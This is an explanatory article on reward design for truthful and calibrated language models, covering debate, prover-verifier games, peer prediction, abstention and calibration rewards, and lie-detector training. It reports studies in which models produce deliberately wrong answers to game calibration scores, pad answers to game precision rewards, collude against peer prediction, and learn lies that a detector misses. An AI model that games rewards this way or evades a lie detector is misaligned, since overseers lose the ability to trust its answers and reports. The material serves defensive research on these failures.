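Debate helped people much less when there was no story to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as "mirror life", before non-expert judges. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a lone consultant made no significant difference (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

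Each question had only two options, so 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing, and a developer using these verdicts as rewards would mislabel more than two answers in five. Among models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9, although that drop could be due to chance.

Debate may also favour what the debaters believe over what is true. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debating subjective questions argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If this carries over to factual questions, debate rewards honesty more directly than accuracy, and two debaters who share a misconception would both argue best for the wrong side.

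### A deceptive prover and a small checker

Making answers easier to check also helps a judge. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make them harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on school mathematics. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them.

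The alternative that Kirchner and colleagues tried uses a large prover and a small verifier, and repeats these steps.

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. As the "helpful" prover it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
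3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and a fresh verifier and prover start the next round.

In the version that worked best, any solution the verifier scored below average for that problem received a reward of −1. A correct solution from the helpful prover that scored 0.8 above average received +0.8, and an incorrect one with the same score received −0.8. A correct solution with a below-average score therefore received a lower reward than an incorrect one with an above-average score. Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but training went less well.

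Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and by the end people could check its solutions as well as the original model's. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from the model trained only for correctness. People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later mistakes harder to spot, but the researchers warn that this test may have been flawed.

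The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid this loss by having one model learn only to solve the problem and a second "translator" model rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

Prover–verifier training still needs an answer key, because the verifier's training and the prover's rewards both depend on known answers. A developer could train on questions that have a key and hope that the prover's clear style and the tougher verifier carry over to questions that don't, but Kirchner and colleagues left training without a full key to future work. The verifier's size also matters. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and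 one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

The researchers also attacked their verifiers with provers rewarded only for being convincing. An attack counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Attacks on verifiers from later rounds took longer to succeed, apparently because those verifiers had already learned from many deceptive solutions.

### Scoring answers against one another

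Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict what others say, because people who report honestly about the same world give related answers. It needs neither an answer key nor a judge of truth. Economists developed it to get honest reports when nobody could check the answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model T's answer before and after seeing model S's answer. S then earns

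log P(T's answer | S's answer) − log P(T's answer).

Suppose S and T answer yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely to be true. Each model privately has the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Before seeing S's answer, the expert gives T's answer a probability of 0.5. Seeing S's answer raises that probability to 0.68 if the two answers match, and S earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31. If they differ, the probability falls to 0.32 and S loses 0.45. The table assumes that the expert continues to expect honest, independent answers.

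| What the models do | How often they agree | S's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| S answers at random, T honestly | 50% | −0.07 |
| S says the opposite of what it thinks, T answers honestly | 32% | −0.21 |
| Both say the opposite of what they think | 68% | 0.07 |
| Both learned from the same faulty source | 95% | 0.27 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 0.31 |

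As long as T is honest, S does best by being honest too. This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning no model can gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models have the same prior expectations, no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. They also prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when expectations differ, provided the group of models is large and varied enough.

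The lower half of the table shows what the method can't detect. Two models that lie in unison score exactly as well as two honest ones. If an expert noticed that both models always say "yes", it would predict their answers, and the models' scores would drop to zero. But noticing that the models share a faulty source would not help, because their shared errors make the answers easier to predict. A third model that knew the truth would lose points for disagreeing with the other two.

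In the training test, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better as a reward than the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The scores also helped expose the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had made misleading through ordinary RLHF.

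Collusion is a problem in practice as well as in theory. With four models answering, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored honest answers higher when one model was deceptive, but scored deceptive answers higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert usually scored honest answers higher even then, so the failure is not inevitable.

Performance also depended heavily on the subject. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best in subjects where answer keys are fairly easy to find. Language models learn from much the same text, so they probably share many misconceptions in general knowledge, and the method rewards shared errors. Scoring 37,000 questions took a modest 20 to 80 hours of graphics-processor time, against 10 to 30 for an ordinary model judge.

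### When rewarding persuasion aids accuracy

Rewarding a model for persuading a judge can make its answers more accurate, but only if an opponent can find its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming and logic problems, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three pairings, a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it had no effect on the score. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both models' error rates before relying on a debate. One critique gave most of the benefit, so long exchanges may not be worthwhile.

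The judge must also be able to check the evidence, and must do so. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. On many expert questions, claims can be checked against statutes, datasets and published trials. Debaters can cite past prices when arguing about house prices in 2035, but no document settles the question.

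Finally, the judge's errors must not follow a pattern that a model can learn. If nine judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 73 per cent of the time. If jargon instead misleads all nine on the same 40 per cent of questions, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, and training on it teaches the model to use jargon. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no way of combining model judges helped significantly, perhaps because models share more of their errors than people do.

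Human judges also have habits that debaters can exploit. Liu and colleagues had 369 participants judge debates about detective stories in which one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only debates in which the tactics had swayed at least one model judge, and they could not show that any single tactic worked alone. Only one side used the tactics in each debate, so the researchers did not test whether the effects would cancel out if both sides used them.

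A developer can look for such patterns before training by running the approval audit's best-of-64 test on debates about questions from the same field with known answers. If the judge's accuracy rises as both debaters choose from more candidate arguments, rewarding persuasion is probably safe up to about that level of optimisation. If accuracy falls, the debaters are improving more at swaying the judge than at exposing each other's mistakes.

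## Build accuracy and calibration into the training reward

The penalties and proper scoring rules that favor admitting doubt on a test can also serve as training rewards, as long as there is a way to check the answers.

### Right, wrong or "I don't know"

The simplest design gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is an error penalty of L = 1. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on this reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a checker scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

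Suppose a group contains only a false name and an "I don't know". A two-way reward, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, gives both answers −1. Both are average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores above average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. It becomes less likely to abstain if all the other answers in the group are correct, because the abstention then scores below average.

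Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They gave it retrieved documents to read and used another language model to check its answers. The table shows percentages of test questions, some calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
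| Imitating the answer key | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| The same, with "I don't know" as the key for hopeless questions | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

"Hopeless" questions are those the model got wrong in all 256 attempts before training.

The three-way reward led to 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the two-way reward. It is therefore the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong.

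The habit also carried over well to school mathematics, where the model abstained on only 2.7 per cent of problems and got 84.6 per cent right. The model that had imitated "I don't know" on questions it could not answer abstained on 91.3 per cent of the same problems, apparently because it had learned to produce the phrase but not when to use it.

The largest model in the study, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, improved less. Its rate of wrong answers, averaged over four question sets, fell from 28.6 to 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 was wrong more often than the trained Llama (28.3 per cent) but also right more often, so the Llama scores higher only if a wrong answer loses at least about twice as many points as a right one earns.

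### Setting the value of an abstention

If the reward is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues trained the model with three values of *a*.

| Value of abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
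| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that an abstention value of 0 is best, but they compare the models by right minus wrong answers, which is the trade-off that value trains for. With a penalty of L = 3 for each wrong answer, the model trained at +0.5 scores 3.1 per 100 questions and the one trained at 0 scores −1.6. A developer should choose the value based on how much harm errors do in the product, and then judge the trained model by the same standard.

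The extra abstentions show how well the models followed their thresholds. Raising the value from 0 to +0.5 added 9.7 abstentions per 100 questions and removed 6.1 right answers, so the model had been right on roughly 63 per cent of the questions it newly declined. That lies between the two thresholds, as it should. Raising the value from −0.5 to 0 added 8.6 abstentions and removed only 1.1 right answers, about 13 per cent of the newly declined questions. At −0.5, where the threshold was 25 per cent, the model should already have declined most of those questions, so it was guessing more than the reward justified.

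A poor checker can train a model to refuse almost everything. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the rules failing to recognise partly correct answers and subtle errors. For example, if the rules accept only 45 of every 100 right answers because the rest are worded differently from the key, even an answer the model knows for certain earns +1 less than half the time, and abstaining gives a higher average reward.

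Adding more information to the reward did not help either. In one version, abstaining earned +1 on the hopeless questions, and the score dropped from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suspect that the list of hopeless questions went out of date as the model learned.

### How right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention

When training models to reason, many developers base the reward only on whether the final answer is right. The two-way reward in the first table works this way, and it cut abstentions from 7.7 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Before training, the model also abstained more and made fewer errors when it took a majority vote over more of its own answers. Training on correctness alone nearly eliminated this improvement.

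*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark called AbstentionBench, on which training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on questions that need long answers. Web searches supported 55.0 per cent of the claims in DeepSeek-V3's answers, but 44.7 per cent of those in the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The figures were 51.4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and 38.3 per cent for the reasoning model QwQ. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning aimed mostly at mathematics and code, but comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the reward.

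One remedy is to mix unanswerable questions into the training data. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a reward for mathematics problems that gives 1 for "I don't know" on an unsolvable problem and 0 for any attempt at it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also requires a 3-billion-parameter model to name the missing information or ask for it after declining, which makes the refusal more useful to the reader. But a model can learn to detect defective questions without learning to recognize the limits of its knowledge, so developers still need to reward abstention on ordinary questions that the model can't answer.

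### Paying for the stated confidence

A three-way reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues had the model state a probability q with each answer, and used the reward

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term pays for correctness, and the second is the Brier score. Apart from its scale, this is the score suggested earlier for tests in which the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, subtracting the expected Brier score from p gives

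expected reward = p² − (q − p)².

The model again does best by reporting the true probability p, which gives an expected reward of p². At p = 0.6, reporting 60 per cent gives 0.36, claiming certainty gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and claiming only 30 per cent gives 0.27. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by finding a better answer. If more careful reasoning raises p from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected reward for an honest report rises from 0.36 to 0.64.

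Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that high confidence would often be unwarranted. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

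| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other question sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the added term nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar subjects, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than it was without training. The model trained this way gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90 per cent, and its answers on those subjects with 80 to 90 per cent confidence were right only about 30 per cent of the time.

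The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than the instruction to discuss doubts. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the other model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. Damani and colleagues found that their model sometimes assigned confidences totalling more than 100 per cent to incompatible answers to the same question. The reward compares stated confidence with the answer key, so it trains honesty only indirectly.

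Damani and colleagues also tried a three-way reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy was the same, 62.1 per cent, but when they forbade the model to abstain and asked for its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31. Wei and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because even a perfectly calibrated model states falsehoods if it always answers. A product can address that objection by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold, but this works only where the stated confidences are reliable, and they are much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

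### When a deliberate mistake earns more

Rewarding calibration too heavily creates an incentive to give wrong answers deliberately, because a false answer stated with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

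Adding a reward for correctness solves this only if it is large enough. If a developer doubles the weight of the Brier score to improve calibration, the reward becomes y − 2(q − y)². An honest report then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correctness reward of 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose only if the weight on the Brier score is at most 1.

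With the logarithmic score, no fixed reward for correctness can ensure that an honest attempt always beats a deliberate mistake, because the penalty grows without limit. If a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), a model has to be about 65 per cent sure before an honest attempt scores better than a deliberate mistake with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this in a guessing game where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic reward, it did so nearly every time and got nothing right. Under the Brier reward, it got 34.4 per cent right, with a calibration error of 0.02.

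On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic reward did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent and calibration error was 0.07, both only slightly worse than with the Brier version. Tan and colleagues did find a selective form of the problem on practical datasets, in which models sacrificed accuracy on some questions to be well calibrated on them. This is harder to notice than a total collapse because overall accuracy may fall by only a few points.

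Another way to remove the incentive is to keep the reward from affecting the answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model write its answer first and then state a confidence from 0 to 10. They applied a logarithmic reward only to the confidence, with limits near 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. On trivia questions, the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. On medical exam questions, which it wasn't trained on, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions the error didn't improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after), although the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better.

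This is a safe choice for a model that already answers well, but it can't improve the answers. Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction with the Brier score and got a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 when one reward trained both the answer and the confidence.

A developer may also want to penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. The reward y − (q − y)² penalises both equally, so a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right loses 0.04 on average whether it claims 80 per cent or 40 per cent. Tan and colleagues construct alternatives by averaging the abstention penalties for different thresholds. One of them gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Under this reward, the same model loses 0.077 by claiming 80 per cent and 0.038 by claiming 40 per cent, and it still can't raise its expected reward by making deliberate mistakes.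 In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalised less. Such a reward might suit a medical assistant, because overstating its confidence is more dangerous than hesitating.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

A page of advice can mix correct and incorrect claims, so automatic methods such as VeriScore, which Chen and colleagues used, check each claim separately. A language model splits the answer into checkable claims, the method searches the web for evidence on each, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. If F of the T claims are supported, the answer's precision is F/T.

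Rewarding precision, the share of claims that are supported, encourages short answers. An answer with one supported claim scores 1, while an answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.9. A careless formula may also give full marks to an empty answer, because it contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues instead divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, which gives the empty answer 0, the single-claim answer 0.5 and the longer answer 0.88.

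Even this version discourages useful detail. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected value of F/(T + 1) only if p is above the answer's current score. A claim that is 80 per cent likely to be supported therefore lowers the expected score of an answer at 0.9 but raises that of an answer at 0.5. The required confidence depends on the answer's current score, not on how much harm the claim would do if it were false.

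Chen and colleagues proposed a reward with three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The second part rewards detail, with diminishing returns, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, and the last column gives the share of comparisons the trained model won.

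| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
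| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only reward did not shorten the answers in this experiment, perhaps because of the altered denominator. The model instead gamed it by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early trial, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

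Rewarding detail made this padding worse, but rewarding relevance mostly fixed it. Chen and colleagues' main version, which has no detail term, raised precision by 23.1 points, produced 23 per cent more supported claims than the original model, and halved the number of unsupported claims per answer.

The researchers trained on their own faster version of VeriScore, then checked their results with the original software and a different judge for relevance. This gives some protection against a model that has only learned the quirks of one checker. But no people verified the claims, which would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. A web search can also support a false claim if enough pages repeat it.

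Counting supported claims doesn't show what an answer left out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore scores answers partly on how many relevant facts they cover from a prepared checklist, and partly on whether their claims are true. A trained reward model checks the claims, so training needs no web searches. This takes fewer resources but brings back the risk of overoptimising a reward model. The checklist is based on verified facts that the original model could already state, so the reward does little to encourage learning new ones.

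Claim checking can also cover the reasoning before an answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that splits the reasoning into sentences, has another model check whether the evidence supports each one, and adds the result to the reward for a correct final answer. The model then gets feedback on where its reasoning went wrong, not just on whether its final answer was right.

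### Combining truth with helpfulness

An assistant also has to be clear, relevant and pleasant to use, so most developers will want to combine a truth score with a preference score. The simplest way is a weighted sum, but then an answer containing a false claim can still score well if it is appealing enough.

Suppose somebody asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One answer is warm and fluent, but one of its ten claims, the dose, is wrong. The other is plain, and all ten of its claims are true. A reward model trained on human preferences rates the appeal of the warm answer at 0.8 and the plain one at 0.5. The gate in the last column gives −1 to an answer that gets the dose wrong, 0 to an abstention, and 1 plus the appeal score to an answer that gets it right.

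| Answer | Share of claims true | Appeal | Equal-weight average | Reward with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming, wrong dose | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −1 |
| Plain, right dose | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The charming answer wins under the weighted sum, although it could injure somebody. The plain answer would win if truth carried more than 75 per cent of the weight. But if the charming answer had made 20 claims and got only the dose wrong, truth would need more than 86 per cent. No fixed weight protects against one dangerous error in a long, otherwise accurate answer, but the gate does, however charming the answer is.

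However, a gate can increase the incentive to guess. In the table, a right answer with an appeal of 0.5 earns 1.5 and a wrong one loses 1, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining once confidence exceeds 40 per cent, rather than 50. The developer can restore the 50 per cent threshold by raising the penalty to 1.5. An abstention also has to score higher than an answer that fails the gate, or the gate will discourage abstention as other right-or-wrong rewards do.

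If an answer has to pass on every claim, the gate's checker also needs to be very reliable. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true claims, an answer with five true claims passes 95 per cent of the time, but one with 50 passes only 60 per cent. The model would again learn to write short answers. Gating only the claims that matter most, such as the dose, and using a softer score for the rest is safer. A gate can also hinder early training on hard questions, because if every answer in a group fails, they all get the same reward and GRPO provides no learning signal.

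A third option is to constrain the rate of false claims. The developer maximises helpfulness while keeping that rate at or below a limit, such as 2 per cent. The penalty for falsehoods rises automatically when the rate is above the limit and falls when it is below, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. But the limit applies to an average. If a tenth of the questions are medical, the model could make false claims in 20 per cent of its medical answers and none elsewhere and still meet the limit. Separate limits for the riskiest subjects would prevent this.

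The experiments had no clear winner. Chen and colleagues used a weighted sum for their relevance reward, which worked well with a small weight. At μ = 0.1, winning the judge's comparison added about as much reward as 10 points of precision, and the trained model lost less than two points of precision.

Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a score for the quality of the reasoning to their three-way reward. Simple addition raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered right minus wrong answers from 37.2 to 36.1. Another version multiplied the +1 for a right answer by the reasoning score, so reasoning counted only when the answer was right. Right minus wrong answers fell to 35.6, and the reasoning score also fell slightly. Multiplying by a score below 1 reduces the reward for right answers but leaves the penalty for wrong ones at 1, which gives the model more reason to abstain.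 It abstained on 25.8 per cent of questions instead of 24.0, though a difference that small could be chance.

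## Train on honesty signals without teaching concealment

Rewards for accuracy and calibration affect honesty only indirectly. To reward honesty directly, a developer needs a signal of dishonesty, such as a lie detector or the model's own account of what it did.

Training a model on an honesty signal can make it stop lying or teach it to lie in ways the signal misses, and in both cases the signal detects fewer lies.

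### A lie detector that alerts the raters

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when each outcome occurs. They built a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a list of facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one conversation, the facts include a log entry showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts in the conversation, so labeling it doesn't require guessing what the model knew.

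In the experiment's hypothetical setup, a developer has two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. Expensive raters recognise and reject every lie, but the developer can't afford to have them read everything. The procedure has three steps.

1. The expensive raters label 5 per cent of the pairs, and the developer trains a lie detector on those labels. The detector is a logistic regression on the model's activations at the end of an answer.
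2. The detector screens the remaining answers. An expensive rater reviews each answer it flags, and the cheap raters decide the rest.
3. The developer trains a model on the resulting choices.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. An undetected lie was therefore chosen over the truth 73 per cent of the time, and the truth was chosen over a detected lie 88 per cent of the time.

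They trained Llama models, mostly with 8 billion parameters, using two methods. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it writes during training. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices scored those answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, so the model writes no answers during training. It learns from existing pairs of answers, and training makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

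With GRPO, the models gave deceptive answers more than 85 per cent of the time when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of lies. A model trained with a detection rate of 57 per cent lied in 93 of 100 answers, while one trained with a rate of 95 per cent lied in 8 of 100. With DPO, deception stayed under 25 per cent at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as detection got worse. *Avoiding AI Deception*, published by FAR.AI, where Cundy and Gleave work, reports that deception with DPO never exceeded 65 per cent, even with the weakest detectors.

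The original Llama model already gave deceptive answers 22 per cent of the time, so a rate just under 25 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The original model typically deceived when the lie was harmless or when, in the conversation, outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie. Some DPO models deceived less often than the original, but much of the benefit of DPO was that it did not make the model far worse.

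The raters' choices help explain the difference between DPO and GRPO. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, the fixed rewards imply that raters choose the lie in about 30 per cent of pairs. A model that copied their choices would lie about that often, and DPO came much closer to this rate than GRPO did. GRPO moves the model towards its own highest-scoring answers, and undetected lies score highest.

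### Why an average detection rate overstates protection

If the detector catches a share d of lies, Cundy and Gleave's formula gives an average reward for lying of

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

The rest of this calculation is not in their paper. A truthful answer earns 1, so if the detector caught lies at random, lying would earn more than honesty only when the detection rate d was below one third. At 70 per cent, the average lie would earn −0.1, and a model seeking reward should tell the truth. In the experiment, models switched to lying at around 70 per cent, more than twice that threshold.

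A detector misses some kinds of lies more often than others, and a model can find those kinds during training. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 lies of two kinds.

| Kind of lie | Number | Caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 7,500 | 90% | −0.7 |
| Less common | 2,500 | 10% | 1.7 |
| All | 10,000 | 70% | −0.1 |

A model that tries both kinds of lie learns to tell the second kind. The detector then catches 10 per cent of the model's lies, although it still catches 70 per cent of those in the original dataset. The developer therefore needs to know how often the detector catches the hardest-to-detect kind of lie that the model can discover.

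A large enough penalty removes the incentive for any kind of lie that the detector sometimes catches, but not for a kind it never catches. If the penalty for a detected lie is P points instead of 1, lying raises the expected score only when d is below 1/(2 + P). Removing the incentive for the second kind of lie would take a penalty of 8 points.

Cundy and Gleave offer a related explanation: when the detector catches nearly every lie, the reward model has too few examples of missed lies to learn what they have in common. They doubt that this is the full explanation. With a reward model that had direct access to the assigned rewards, lowering the detection rate from 88 to 70 per cent raised the share of missed lies it recognised from 35 to 55 per cent, but the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25 to about 90 per cent.

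This better-informed reward model also raised the required detection rate. In an appendix, the switch to honesty occurs at a detection rate of about 75 per cent with this model and about 60 per cent with the ordinary one. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the second figure is lower than the one in the main results. But a system that learns more from the same labels evidently needs a better detector, so more capable models may need better detectors than these results suggest.

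Developers may use detectors in training anyway, because random checks are expensive. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies. A detector trained on 300 lies catches 80 per cent of them and also flags 5 per cent of the honest answers. Finding the 300 lies and reviewing everything the detector flags take about 18,000 expert labels. Checking the same number of answers at random would catch only 15 per cent of the lies, so training would reward lying.

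### The KL penalty, false alarms and four recommendations

The KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model, greatly reduced deception when the detector was mediocre. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, at a detection rate of about 68 per cent, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 cut deception under GRPO from a peak of 95 per cent to as little as 25 per cent. When the detector caught about 91 per cent of lies, the penalty mattered much less, and under DPO it made no significant difference. The reference model in these experiments was mostly honest, and the same penalty would preserve lying if the reference model lied.

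Lowering a detector's threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. Catching about 68 per cent of lies meant flagging 0.1 per cent of honest answers, and catching 91 per cent meant flagging 1 per cent. Catching more than 99 per cent meant flagging more than 10 per cent.

If an expert reviews every flag, these false alarms only waste the expert's time. Cundy and Gleave also tried skipping the review and giving −1 to every flagged answer, honest or not. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, this would save 48,600 expert reviews. In preliminary runs, the models were mostly honest at detection rates between 80 and 90 per cent, but deception rose again above 90 per cent, probably because the reward also penalised honest answers.

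Cundy and Gleave recommend off-policy training, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest model, and a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies in the relevant kind of material. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

Some of this advice is hard to follow. Off-policy methods usually produce weaker models than on-policy ones, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models now use very small KL penalties. They also tested only one dataset, used simulated raters and did not measure how useful the answers were. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. Detectors became slightly more accurate on larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, but larger models should also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected.

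### Reading a frozen copy of the model

If a detector reads the activations of the model being trained, training can change those activations as well as the model's answers. One precaution is to run the detector on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights don't change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

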